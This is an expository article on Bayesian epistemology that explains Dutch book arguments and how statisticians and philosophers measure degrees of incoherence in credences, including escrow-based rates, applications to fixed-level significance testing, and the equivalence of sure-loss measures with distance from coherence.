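# Degrees of incoherence and bounded Dutch-book losses

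## What is incoherence, and why measure its degree?

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. Its central rule, probabilism, is that a rational agent's degrees of belief follow the laws of probability. Degrees of belief that break those laws are incoherent. The classic argument against incoherence is that a bettor can sell an incoherent agent a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses the agent money however things turn out. Both the rule and the argument only separate coherent agents from incoherent ones. Since around 1990, a number of philosophers and statisticians have looked for ways to grade incoherent agents by how far they depart from the laws of probability and how much money they could lose as a result.

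### Credences and fair prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for certainty that the proposition is true. Someone fairly confident that it will rain tomorrow might have credence 0.8 in rain. Three probability axioms apply to credences in a finite set of propositions. No credence is below 0. Any tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The credences in a proposition and its negation therefore add up to 1.

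Real agents have credences in some propositions and none in others, so their credences can conflict without violating the axioms. For example, an agent might give each of three runners credence 0.4 of winning a race with no ties, but have no credence in any combination, such as "the first or the second will win". No instance of the third axiom applies, yet the credences add up to 1.2 and exactly one runner will win. The generally used definition of coherence covers this case. Credences are coherent if some probability distribution over the possible worlds agrees with all of them, where a possible world is a way of settling which of the propositions are true. The race has three worlds, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't all be 0.4.

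Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 linked credences to betting prices. Suppose a bet pays $1, called the stake, if it rains and nothing otherwise. An agent with credence 0.8 in rain expects the bet to pay 80 cents on average, so 80 cents is its fair price. At that price the agent is equally happy to buy or sell the bet, where selling means taking 80 cents now and paying out $1 if it rains. The fair price is the credence times the stake. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares measuring credences this way to weighing iron on a balance. The fair price reveals the credence, and the $1 stake is a unit of measurement, like a standard kilogram.

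Two assumptions in this arrangement matter later. One is that the agent has a single price for each bet and will either buy or sell the bet at that price. The other, which Hájek calls the package principle in *Dutch Book Arguments*, is that the agent values a collection of bets at the sum of what they would pay for each separately.

### The Dutch book theorem

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in a proposition q and 0.6 in not-q. A bettor offers the agent a $1 bet on each, at the agent's own prices of $0.50 and $0.60.

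| | Agent pays | Agent receives if q is true | Agent receives if q is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on q | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Bet on not-q | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Both bets | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |

The agent pays $1.10 for something that returns exactly $1 in every possible world, a sure loss of 10 cents. The bettor needs to know only the agent's prices and needs no inside information about q.

When the credences add up to too little, the bettor buys bets from the agent instead of selling them. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, gives the example of a man with credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it won't. The bettor buys a $1 bet on each from him for a total of 40 cents. The man must pay out $1 however the coin lands, so he is sure to lose 60 cents. Violating the third axiom also allows a Dutch book. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in A, 0.2 in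 B and 0.5 in "A or B", where A and B exclude each other. The agent will buy $1 bets on A and B for a total of 60 cents and sell a $1 bet on "A or B" for 50 cents. The agent loses 10 cents whatever happens, because the two bets bought pay the same total as the bet sold.

De Finetti's theorem covers all such cases at once: an agent's credences are incoherent if and only if there is a Dutch book against them. The direction from incoherence to a sure loss usually goes by the name of the Dutch book theorem. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that coherent credences never permit a Dutch book. Hájek complains that presentations often leave the converse out, and the complaint is fair. If coherent agents were open to sure losses as well, the losses would be no reason to be coherent. (People who break the probability axioms will also eventually die, he points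 out, and so will everyone else.)

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives a geometric picture of the theorem, which it credits to de Finetti. The agent's credences are a point in space, with one coordinate per proposition. Each possible world is also a point, with a 1 for every true proposition and a 0 for every false one. The coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of the worlds. For q and not-q, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences form the straight line between them. The agent in the table is just off that line, at (0.5, 0.6).

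The theorem holds because a flat boundary separates any point outside the region of coherent credences from every world. If an agent's credences lie at such a point, stakes set at right angles to the boundary cost the agent more than they return in every world. Conversely, if the credences match a probability distribution, each bet has an average net payoff of zero under that distribution. Any finite collection of bets then also averages zero, so it cannot lose money in every world.

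In symbols, if c₁, …, cₙ are the credences, S₁, …, Sₙ the stakes (negative where the agent sells) and wᵢ is 1 or 0 according to whether the i-th proposition is true in world w, then the agent's net gain in w is

S₁(w₁ − c₁) + … + Sₙ(wₙ − cₙ).

A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes this sum negative for every w.

The result depends on which worlds count as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of "nothing is both red and green all over", which is necessarily true but isn't a truth of logic. An agent could satisfy axioms that mention only logical truths, bet against this proposition, and lose for certain. The theorem holds in both directions only if "coherent" and "sure loss" are defined using the same set of possible worlds.

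### What a Dutch book shows

Critics of the Dutch book argument accept the mathematics but dispute the step from "a Dutch book exists" to "the agent is irrational". The standard objection is that nobody has to bet, so an incoherent agent who sees a sharp bettor coming can turn down every offer. Most people rightly believe that no such bettor is nearby, and Hájek sees no reason why the mere possibility of one should matter to them, just as the possibility of dying a painful death in Venice is hardly a reason to avoid going there.

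The agent in the table would pay $1.10 for the pair of bets, but would be equally willing to sell the pair for $1.10 and so make 10 cents for certain. Hájek calls the parallel argument in favour of incoherence the "Czech Book Argument". He stops the two arguments from cancelling out by having agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Even so, an incoherent agent might end up on the winning side, so a merely possible loss seems a weak objection to incoherence.

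The usual reply is that a Dutch book shows something already wrong with the agent's valuations, even if no bettor ever turns up to take the agent's money. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", and he thought this absurd. In the table, the two bets together pay $1 for certain. An agent who would give $1 for a certain dollar, but $1.10 for the same dollar split into a bet on q and a bet on not-q, has put two values on one thing. The philosopher Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency".

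The reply has its own critics. An agent with credence 0.9 in Fermat's Last Theorem, who hasn't heard that it has been proved, is open to a sure loss, yet it's hard to find two conflicting valuations there because the book involves only one bet at one price. Where the book needs several bets, the reply also relies on the package principle, which fails for ordinary people betting money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. This person might gladly risk $2 on either of two wagers but refuse to take both, since losing both would mean walking home. David Christensen answered by considering only "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally, and arguing that beliefs that are defective in them are defective in anyone. His critics respond that the defect lies in the simple agent's beliefs and preferences taken together,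 so it doesn't obviously carry over to someone with different preferences.

The inconsistency reading seems right for the agents the theorems describe, who price bets by their credences and add the prices up. It is less secure as an account of what is wrong with other incoherent agents. The choice of reading matters for measurement. If a Dutch book displays an inconsistency, the gap between $1.10 and $1 is interesting in itself, even if no one ever bets. If it is a forecast of harm, the harm depends on whom the agent meets, how large the stakes are and whether the agent can refuse to bet.

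### Why the theorem gives no degrees

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, describe de Finetti's argument as a zero-sum game. The agent announces prices, and the bettor then picks the stakes and the direction of each bet. The theorem yields only "a simple dichotomy" between prices that let the bettor guarantee a win and prices that don't.

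The size of the sure loss can't serve as the missing scale, because the bettor chooses the stakes. Every term in the formula for the agent's net gain has a stake as a factor, so multiplying all the stakes by 1,000 multiplies the loss by 1,000. The agent with credences 0.5 and 0.6 loses 10 cents on $1 bets and $100 on $1,000 bets, even though its credences are the same in both cases. The agent will accept the larger bets, since by assumption the fair price rises in proportion to the stake.

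The raw loss is also a poor way to compare agents. Someone with credences 0.5 and 0.501 in q and not-q loses a tenth of a cent on $1 bets, but a bettor who sets the stakes at $100,000 takes $100 from this nearly coherent person, a thousand times what the first agent lost on $1 bets. Without a limit on stakes, any incoherent agent can lose any amount, so the raw loss depends on how high the bettor sets the stakes. A useful measure has to divide the loss by something that grows with the stakes. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), by the same three statisticians, divides it by an amount that each side puts at risk.

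### Why anyone wants degrees

One reason to measure degrees of incoherence is that full coherence is out of reach. A coherent agent who has any opinion about a logical truth must be certain of it, however long the proof. The same requirement applies to mathematical facts. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, use the example of the sixth decimal digit of pi. The digit is 2, so any other expected value is incoherent. But it is surely sensible, before doing the calculation, to think all ten digits equally likely and so to expect 4.5. They connect the example to the statistician Leonard Savage's challenge of how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn something just by thinking or computing.

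In cases like this, coherence can even conflict with good judgement. An agent might have to post a price on a proposition that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees a Dutch book, while a price of 0 or 1 might be right and lose nothing. But a credence of 0.5 fits the agent's evidence far better than certainty either way, so we learn rather little about how well the agent is thinking by calling it incoherent.

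Rounding also makes this verdict look coarse. If an agent rounds a credence of one third in each of three equally likely outcomes to two decimals, the credences add up to 0.99. An agent who sells a $1 bet on each outcome for 33 cents then takes in 99 cents and pays out $1. If the agent rounds to ten decimals instead, the loss is one ten-billionth of a dollar. Both agents are incoherent and open to a Dutch book, so they fall in the same category under the theorem, even though the first loses a hundred million times as much as the second.

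Some philosophers have concluded that an ideal nobody can meet has no bearing on real thinkers. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, replied with the example of a machinist making a cylindrical part on a lathe. No part will be a perfect cylinder, but the specification is still useful because it makes one part better than another and gives the workshop a reason to buy a better lathe. Coherence could do the same for credences, provided there is a definite sense in which one incoherent agent comes closer to it than another, and Zynda went on to propose such an ordering. Without one, trying to be more coherent looks pointless because, in Konek's words, "a miss by an inch is no better than a miss by a mile".

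A rounder machine part works better because it fits its housing and wears more slowly, but the analogy doesn't show what an agent gains by having credences that are only slightly incoherent. The obvious candidate is protection from sure loss, since sure loss was the original complaint against incoherence. But this is a benefit only if the losses shrink along with the incoherence, and with unlimited stakes they don't. We therefore need to ask what limits on the bettor, if any, ensure that slight incoherence leads to only slight loss.

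## How is a sure betting loss turned into a measure?

Between 1998 and 2003, Carnegie Mellon University statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed a family of measures that divide an agent's sure loss by the money at risk in the bets. In 1998 they treated each bet as an investment by both parties and measured each party's guaranteed return. They suggested arbitrage in financial markets as one use, where a trader who sees a riskless profit also wants to know how much capital it would tie up.

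In a race that exactly one of three runners will win, an agent has credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in the three possible winners, which add up to 1.5. A bettor who sells the agent a $1 bet on each runner at prices equal to these credences collects $1.50 and pays back $1, so the agent loses 50 cents whoever wins. Measures of incoherence differ in what they divide this loss by.

### Loss, escrow and rate

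As before, a bet with stake a at credence p pays the agent a(1 − p) if the proposition is true and −ap if it is false, where a is negative if the agent sells. The guaranteed loss, G, is the agent's total loss in the world where the bets turn out best for them. If the agent breaks even or makes money in some world, G is zero.

An escrow is ordinarily money that a third party holds until a deal is complete. Here it is the amount, e, that a party would have to set aside to cover the bets. The rate is

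H = G / e,

and the agent's degree of incoherence is the highest value of H that the bettor can reach by choosing the stakes.

The escrow for one bet is straightforward. An agent who pays 60 cents for a $1 bet on the first runner can lose at most 60 cents, and the bettor who sold it can lose at most 40. For several bets at once, there is more than one reasonable way to combine the individual amounts. Seidenfeld and colleagues impose seven conditions on any rule for doing so:

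1. For a single bet, the escrow is the most that the party could lose on it.
2. The total escrow depends only on the escrows of the individual bets.
3. Multiplying every individual escrow by a positive number multiplies the total by the same number.
4. The order of the bets makes no difference.
5. The total never falls when an individual escrow rises, and it changes continuously.
6. A bet with an escrow of zero adds nothing.
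7. The total is no more than the sum of the individual escrows.

The third condition solves the problem of scale, because G and e then grow in proportion to the stakes and H stays the same. The seventh condition is reasonable because nobody needs to set aside more than they would lose if every bet went wrong at once.

The conditions also set a minimum for the total. Suppose the agent's escrows on the three runners are 60, 70 and 20 cents. If we reduce the 60 and the 20 to zero, the fifth condition ensures that the total doesn't rise. The fourth and sixth conditions let us ignore the two empty bets, and the first makes the total for the remaining bet 70 cents. The original total was therefore at least 70 cents, the largest single escrow, and by the seventh condition it was at most $1.50, the sum of all three. Taking the maximum and taking the sum are the two extreme rules, but there are others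 between them. For instance, the square root of the sum of the squares satisfies all seven conditions and gives about 94 cents.

The two extremes correspond to different restrictions on betting. Under the sum, every additional bet uses up more of a budget, so a bet that contributes little to the sure loss may not be worth including. Under the maximum, once one bet is included, further bets with the same or smaller escrows use up no more of the budget. Both restrictions are still in use. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), for example, lists work by De Bona and Finger that limits the stake on each bet and work by Andrews and Sarkar that limits the total stake across all bets.

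### Whose money is at risk?

The escrow also depends on whose exposure it covers. If it covers the agent's, H is the rate of loss, meaning the agent is certain to lose at least that share of the money they commit. If it covers the bettor's, H is the rate of gain, the bettor's guaranteed return on capital. Seidenfeld and colleagues add a neutral version, in which the escrow for a bet is the absolute value of its stake. This departs from the first condition, but on an ordinary bet at a price between 0 and 1, the stake is the sum of what each party could lose, such as 60 cents for the agent and 40 cents for the bettor.

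For the race, these choices give four different degrees. The rates of loss and gain here both use the sum of the individual escrows, while the neutral measure has a sum version and a max version.

| Measure | Best bets for the bettor | Sure loss ($) | Escrow ($) | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of loss | $1 on each runner | 0.50 | 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.20 = 1.50 | 1/3 |
| Rate of gain | $1 on each of the first two | 0.30 | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 | 3/7 |
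| Neutral/sum | $1 on each runner | 0.50 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1/6 |
| Neutral/max | $1 on each runner | 0.50 | 1 | 1/2 |

The agent's beliefs are the same in every row, so a degree of incoherence means little until we know which escrow it uses. A degree of 1/2 on one measure doesn't indicate worse credences than 1/3 on another.

The measures can differ on which of two agents is more incoherent. Compare our agent with someone who has credence 0.52 in each runner. The second agent's credences add up to 1.56, so their rate of loss is 0.56/1.56, or about 0.36, which is higher than our agent's 1/3. But the bettor's rate of gain against them is 0.56/1.44, or about 0.39, which is lower than the 3/7 against our agent. The second agent is certain to lose a larger share of what they put in, but a bettor with limited capital would rather bet against the first.

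### The theorems for a partition

The three runners form a partition, a set of events exactly one of which will happen. Partitions have simple formulas for the rate of loss. Let n be the number of events and s the sum of the agent's credences in them, where each credence is between 0 and 1.

If s is above 1, the bettor does best by selling the agent bets with equal stakes on all the events, and the rate of loss is

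H = (s − 1) / s.

Equal stakes maximize the rate. Suppose the agent pays a total of P for the bets and the largest stake is M. The agent gets back the stake on whichever event happens, which is at most M, so the guaranteed loss is P − M. Since the agent could lose the whole price of any one bet, P is also the agent's escrow, and the rate is (P − M)/P, or 1 − M/P. Raising any smaller stakes to M increases P without changing M, and so increases the rate. Once all the stakes are equal, P is s times M and the rate is 1 − 1/s, or (s − 1)/s. For the race, this is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

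If s is below 1, the bettor does best by buying bets with equal stakes from the agent, and

H = (1 − s) / (n − s).

With $1 stakes, the agent takes in s and pays out $1, a loss of 1 − s. The agent could lose $1 minus the price on each bet, and over n bets these amounts add up to an escrow of n − s. Konek's man, who has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in not-heads, loses 60 cents on $1 bets. His escrow is $1.60, so his rate of loss is 0.60/1.60 = 0.375.

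The formula also gives different rates of loss for the two agents who rounded one third to different numbers of decimals. With two decimals, the credences add up to 0.99 and the rate of loss is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.5%. With ten decimals, the rate is about one part in 20 billion.

The two formulas give different rates of loss for errors of the same size. If the three credences added up to 1.01 instead of 0.99, the rate would be about 1 percent, twice as high. Buying bets on all three events risks about $1 in total, while selling them risks about $2, so the same one-cent loss is a smaller share of the money the seller risks. The difference grows with the number of events.

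### Why the best bets can leave something out

When the credences add up to a number s that is less than 1, the bettor buys a $1 bet on every event, pays s dollars in total and gets back $1. The rate of gain is therefore (1 − s)/s. Against Konek's man, the bettor pays 40 cents to make 60, a rate of 1.5. The rate of gain has no upper limit, whereas the rate of loss can never exceed 1, because nobody can be certain to lose more than the most they could lose.

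When the credences add up to more than 1, the bettor may get a higher rate by ignoring some of them. In the race, a bettor who sells $1 bets on only the first two runners collects $1.30 and pays out at most $1, gaining at least 30 cents. Taking each bet separately, the bettor could lose at most 40 cents on the first and 30 cents on the second, so the rate is 0.30/0.70, or 3/7. Selling a bet on the third runner as well would add 20 cents to the guaranteed gain but 80 cents to the possible losses, lowering the rate to 0.50/1.50, or 1/3.

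Under the general rule given by Schervish and colleagues, the bettor adds events in descending order of credence and stops at k events once their credences add up to at least 1 + (k − 1)p, where p is the next credence on the list. For the race, the first two credences add up to 1.3 and the threshold is 1 + 0.2, so the bettor stops at two. If the agent's credence in the third runner had been above 0.3, the extra bet would have been worth making.

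The rate of loss on a partition thus depends only on the total of the credences, while the rate of gain also depends on how the agent spreads them. An agent with credence 0.5 in each runner has the same total as our agent, 1.5, and so the same rate of loss. But the best rate of gain against that agent is only 1/3, achieved by betting on all three runners.

The neutral/sum measure can leave events out for a similar reason. Bets on the first two runners alone give a sure loss of 0.30/2, or 0.15, per dollar of stake. The third bet adds 20 cents of sure loss per dollar, just enough to raise this ratio. If the credence in the third runner were 0.1, including the bet would lower the ratio. Critics object that a measure that picks out the most profitable bets can overlook incoherence elsewhere in an agent's beliefs.

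### The case for a neutral measure

The theorems for partitions assume that no credence is incoherent on its own. A credence of 0.99 in a tautology violates this assumption, and the rate of loss then gives odd results. The bettor buys a $1 bet on the tautology for 99 cents and collects the dollar. The agent is certain to lose one cent, which is also the most the agent could lose, so the rate of loss is 1, the highest possible. An agent with credence 0.5 in the tautology loses 50 cents out of a possible 50, which is also a rate of 1. If the credence rises to exactly 1, the rate drops to zero. The rate of gain can't be used instead, because the bettor can't lose anything and so there is no escrow to divide by.

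The neutral measure gives 0.01 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. Seidenfeld and colleagues use it for failures of logical or mathematical knowledge for this reason: it changes continuously with the agent's prices, and the rates of loss and gain don't. For a quantity with a fixed value, the neutral degree is just the difference between the agent's estimate and the true value. Someone who expects the sixth decimal digit of pi to be 4.5, when it is in fact 2, has a degree of 2.5. (It can exceed 1 because a digit, unlike the truth value of a proposition, can be larger than 1.)

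Whether slight incoherence comes with only a slight loss therefore depends partly on the escrow. If an agent's credence in a tautology is just below 1, the incoherence is maximal when the loss is measured against the agent's own exposure, but close to zero when measured against the stake. The neutral measures seem better for anyone who wants small errors to count as small, and they also equal distances between the agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones.

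### Separate buying and selling prices

So far the agent has been willing to buy or sell each bet at a single price. Real bettors and bookmakers usually keep a gap between their buying and selling prices. Someone might pay up to 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a runner wins, but refuse to sell the same bet for less than 60 cents. Statisticians call the highest buying price the agent's lower probability for the event and the lowest selling price the upper probability.

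The results for the rate of loss carry over with little change. On a partition where each pair of prices is coherent on its own, the agent is incoherent only if the buying prices add up to more than 1 or the selling prices to less than 1. In the first case the formula (s − 1)/s applies to the buying prices, and in the second (1 − s)/(n − s) applies to the selling prices. Our agent could escape the Dutch book by buying only at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 while still selling at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, because the buying prices would then add up to exactly 1.

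C. A. B. Smith proved in 1961 that any convex set of probability distributions (one that contains every weighted average of its members) provides an agent with prices that avoid a Dutch book. The agent's buying price for each event is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set assigns it, and the selling price is the highest.

An agent's caution can also depend on the size of the bet. In *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, Nau (1989) let people attach a confidence weight between 0 and 1 to each lower probability. A person might have confidence 0.5 that an event is at least 65 percent likely, confidence 0.8 that it is at least 60 percent likely, and full confidence that it is at least 55 percent likely. Nau interpreted these weights as limits on the stakes the person would accept at each price. Schervish and colleagues acknowledge that this framework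 includes their rate of loss as a special case.

### What the bettor's choices reveal

The rule for leaving events out can also be explained by what a coherent bettor would have to believe to like each bet. Schervish and colleagues use an epsilon-contamination model, a set of probability distributions that statisticians originally used to guard against errors in their assumptions. Given one distribution, p*, and a number ε between 0 and 1, the set contains every mixture (1 − ε)p* + εq, where q can be any distribution. A person with this model trusts p* except for a fraction ε of the probability, which might go anywhere. For a single event in the partition, the lowest probability in the set is (1 − ε)p*, when q gives the event probability 0, and the highest is (1 − ε)p* + ε, when q gives it probability 1.

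If the agent's credences add up to s < 1, the bettor can treat them as the lowest probabilities in such a model, with ε = 1 − s. The bettor will then consider every bet they buy fair or favorable.

If the credences add up to more than 1, the bettor is selling and would want to treat them as the highest probabilities, but this isn't always possible. The highest probabilities for n events add up to 1 + (n − 1)ε, so for the race ε would have to be 0.25. Every runner's highest probability would then be at least 0.25, but the agent's credence in the third runner is only 0.2.

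The bettor can instead match the model to the first two runners alone, with no weight on the third in p*. The highest probabilities, 0.6 and 0.7, then require ε to be 0.3. The third runner's probability could also be as high as 0.3, so a bettor who sold a $1 bet on that runner for 20 cents could be selling too cheaply. Leaving out that bet avoids this risk. The model starts to fit all three prices at a credence of 0.3 in the third runner, as in the calculation of returns.

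### Significance tests as bets

The statisticians' main worked application was to significance testing, which compares a null hypothesis, often that some effect doesn't exist, with an alternative. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type-1 error, and failing to reject a false one is a type-2 error. Many scientists fix the chance of a type-1 error at 5 percent whatever the sample size, then use the test with the lowest chance of a type-2 error. Bayesian statisticians have long known that this practice doesn't fit with maximizing expected utility. In *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) set out to measure how incoherent it is, so as to tell slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones.

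Seidenfeld and colleagues use the example of a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution, whose mean is 0 under the null hypothesis and 1 under the alternative. A larger sample reduces the standard deviation of the average. They compare the convention of testing both small and large samples at the 5 percent level with testing a small sample at 7 percent and a large one at 3 percent.

| Sample | 5% convention: type 1, type 2 | Other tests: type 1, type 2 |
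|---|---|---|
| Small (standard deviation 1.333) | 0.05, 0.814 | 0.07, 0.766 |
| Large (standard deviation 0.333) | 0.05, 0.088 | 0.03, 0.131 |
| A fair coin decides which sample | 0.05, 0.451 | 0.05, 0.449 |

Someone who follows the convention prefers the 5 percent test in each of the first two rows. But if a coin toss decides which sample the scientist gets, the other pair of tests has the same chance of a type-1 error and a very slightly smaller chance of a type-2 error. David Cox published the basic observation in 1958.

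The three statisticians turned the preferences into bets to measure the incoherence. Suppose that either kind of error costs one unit. The risk of a test, meaning its expected cost, is then its type-1 error rate if the null hypothesis is true and its type-2 error rate if the alternative is true. A statistician who prefers the 5 percent test on the small sample should be willing to pay out its risk and receive the risk of the 7 percent test. This trade gains 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02 if the null hypothesis is true and loses 0.814 − 0.766 = 0.048 if the alternative is true. Buying a bet on the null hypothesis with a stake of 0.068 for a price of 0.048, or about 0.706 per unit of stake, has the same payoffs.

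By the same reasoning, the statistician loses 0.02 on the large sample if the null hypothesis is true and gains 0.043 if the alternative is true. This amounts to selling a bet on the null hypothesis for about 0.683 per unit. A coherent agent would have a single credence in the null hypothesis before seeing any data, whatever the sample size. Under the convention, the statistician buys at 0.706 and sells at 0.683, so a bettor who takes the other side of both bets at $1 each gains a little over two cents whichever hypothesis is true.

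The formula for partitions turns this into a rate. Selling a bet on the null hypothesis at 0.683 is the same as buying one on the alternative at 0.317. The two buying prices add up to 1.023, so the rate of loss is about 2 percent. A bettor who chose comparison tests with levels closer to 5 percent could raise this sum and therefore the rate.

### Should scientists care?

Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, doubts that this Dutch book should persuade a scientist who isn't already a Bayesian. In his view, scientists have a compelling reason to change their methods only if their actual commitments lead them to defeat their own aims, and the existence of some set of losing bets isn't enough. He also notes that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane were trying to measure incoherence and never claimed that their result obliged anyone to change.

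He objects to the way the bettor turns the two trades into $1 bets. The bettor has to multiply the first by about 15 and the second by about 16, which is ordinary in gambling, but it is hard to say what it could mean in a laboratory. It can't mean running the test 15 times, because repeating a test on the same data achieves nothing, and the multipliers needn't be whole numbers.

The multipliers might instead be the probabilities with which a coin toss selects each test. But then the argument depends on how to evaluate such mixtures, and statisticians disagree about that. Many accept a principle that only the test actually performed matters, so they can disregard the last row of the table.

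Malinsky thinks the same mathematics supports a better argument, with no bets, coins or prior probabilities. Suppose a scientist tests the same hypothesis on both samples. Under the 5 percent convention, the two type-1 error rates add up to 0.10 and the two type-2 error rates to 0.902. With the other pair of tests, the totals are 0.10 and 0.897. Classical statisticians already accept that they should prefer one test to another if its risk is never higher and sometimes lower. If they apply this principle to a series of tests as well as to single tests, it conflicts with using the same significance level at every sample size.

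This argument is more persuasive for working scientists, but it applies less widely than the table might suggest, because both samples must bear on the same pair of hypotheses. Suppose the small sample comes from a study where the null hypothesis is true and the large one from an unrelated study where the alternative is true. The relevant error rates are then 0.05 and 0.088 under the convention and 0.07 and 0.131 under the other tests, so the convention has the lower total, 0.138 against 0.201. The argument therefore counts less against a psychologist who uses the 5 percent level for a career of unrelated experiments than against a team that repeatedly tests one hypothesis as its data accumulate.

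Malinsky's own example, from particle physics, is of the second kind. Physicists generally claim to have observed a new particle only if the chance of a type-1 error is below about 3 in 10 million, the "five sigma" criterion. The two experiments that announced a particle resembling the Higgs boson in July 2012 had been collecting data since 2009 and continued afterwards. Physicists defend the strict threshold by pointing to the serious harm false discoveries do, and weaker results have often disappeared when more data came in. These are good reasons for a low threshold, but not for using the same threshold at every sample size. Following a 2008 paper by Scott Berry and Kert Viele, Malinsky recommends lowering the permitted type-1 error rate as the sample grows. If the rates are chosen suitably, the combined chances of type-1 and type-2 errors can be lower than under the fixed convention.

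## How is sure loss related to distance from coherence?

Each neutral measure of incoherence equals a distance from coherence, so "slightly incoherent" can mean "close to some coherent assignment", and we can use that distance to calculate how much a bettor could be sure to win.

### The coherent set and the distance to it

In de Finetti's geometric picture, credences and worlds are points, and the coherent assignments are the weighted averages of the worlds. These averages form the convex hull of the worlds. With finitely many worlds it is a polytope, a flat-sided shape with a world at each corner. For the race with three runners, it is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For the propositions A, B and "A and B", it is a tetrahedron with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

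An agent's degree of incoherence is then the distance from their point to the nearest point of the polytope. There are several ways to measure the distance between credences c₁, …, cₙ and coherent credences p₁, …, pₙ:

- L1 distance: |c₁ − p₁| + … + |cₙ − pₙ|
- Euclidean distance: the square root of (c₁ − p₁)² + … + (cₙ − pₙ)²
- Largest-gap distance: the largest of |c₁ − p₁|, …, |cₙ − pₙ|

All three distances belong to a family called the p-norms. A p-norm raises each difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the pth root. L1 has p = 1, Euclidean distance has p = 2, and the largest gap is the limit as p grows. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, trace the use of these distances to the computer scientists Matthias Thimm and Nico Potyka.

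Finger (2016), in *Practical Reasoning, Inconsitency and Modelling*, describes an agent with credence 0.5 in A, 0.9 in B and 0.25 in "A and B". Coherence requires a credence of at least 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4 in the conjunction, so the agent's is 0.15 too low. Lowering the first two credences by 0.05 and raising the third by 0.05, to 0.45, 0.85 and 0.30, makes them coherent. The L1 distance from coherence is 0.15, the Euclidean distance is about 0.087 and the largest gap is 0.05. Under L1, raising only the third credence to 0.40 gives another nearest point, also at distance 0.15.

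Thimm and Potyka worked on knowledge bases, collections of probabilities that a computer uses for reasoning and that may come from sources that disagree. De Bona's *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* gives the example of doctors who say that a patient has both of two symptoms with probability at least 60 percent, the first without the second with probability at least 50 percent, and the first with probability at most 80 percent. The first two figures imply that at least 110 percent of patients have the first symptom. An engineer repairing these figures wants to know how far they must move. The smallest total change that makes them consistent is 30 percentage points, for instance by lowering the first two bounds by 10 points each and raising the third by 10.

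Thimm's early proposal, also called *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012), measures inconsistency by the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities coherent, where each probability can move up or down. Critics objected that such distances were merely geometrical and had no practical meaning. Statisticians' betting measures had a clear meaning, but there was no efficient general method of computing them.

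### The theorem and its proof

De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, solved both problems by proving that the two kinds of measure coincide. For credences in any finite set of propositions:

- the largest sure loss with every stake at most 1 equals the L1 distance to the coherent set;
- the largest sure loss with a total stake of at most 1 equals the largest-gap distance to the coherent set.

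The neutral measures use the absolute value of each stake, so buying and selling count alike. The neutral/max measure is therefore the L1 distance from coherence, and the neutral/sum measure is the distance given by the largest gap.

To prove this, suppose that the bettor chooses stakes S₁, …, Sₙ. In world w, the agent loses

S₁(c₁ − w₁) + … + Sₙ(cₙ − wₙ).

The sure loss is the smallest value of this sum over all the worlds, and the bettor wants stakes that make it as large as possible. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) both prove the total-stake version by the argument below. The other version needs only a small change at the end.

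We first let w be any coherent assignment, not just any world, which doesn't change the smallest value of the sum. A coherent assignment is a weighted average of worlds, and the sum is linear in w, so its value at a coherent assignment is the same weighted average of its values at the worlds. That average is never below the smallest of those values. For example, suppose an agent has credences 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q. The agent pays 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if q is true, and 30 cents for a bet that returns 50 cents if q is false. The agent gains 20 cents if q is true and loses 30 cents if it is false, so the average result under any coherent assignment is between a 20-cent gain and a 30-cent loss.

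The problem is now a game in which the bettor chooses the stakes and an opponent then chooses a coherent assignment p to minimize the agent's loss. If the opponent chose first, the bettor could react to p and would do at least as well. The minimax theorem implies that the bettor would do no better. The theorem requires that the payoff be linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed, and that each player choose from a closed, bounded and convex set. The stakes allowed under either limit and the coherent assignments both form such sets.

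The proof needs the first step because the worlds alone don't form a convex set. With $1 stakes, a bettor who knew which world was actual could take at least 90 cents from the agent with credences 0.5 and 0.6, instead of 10 cents.

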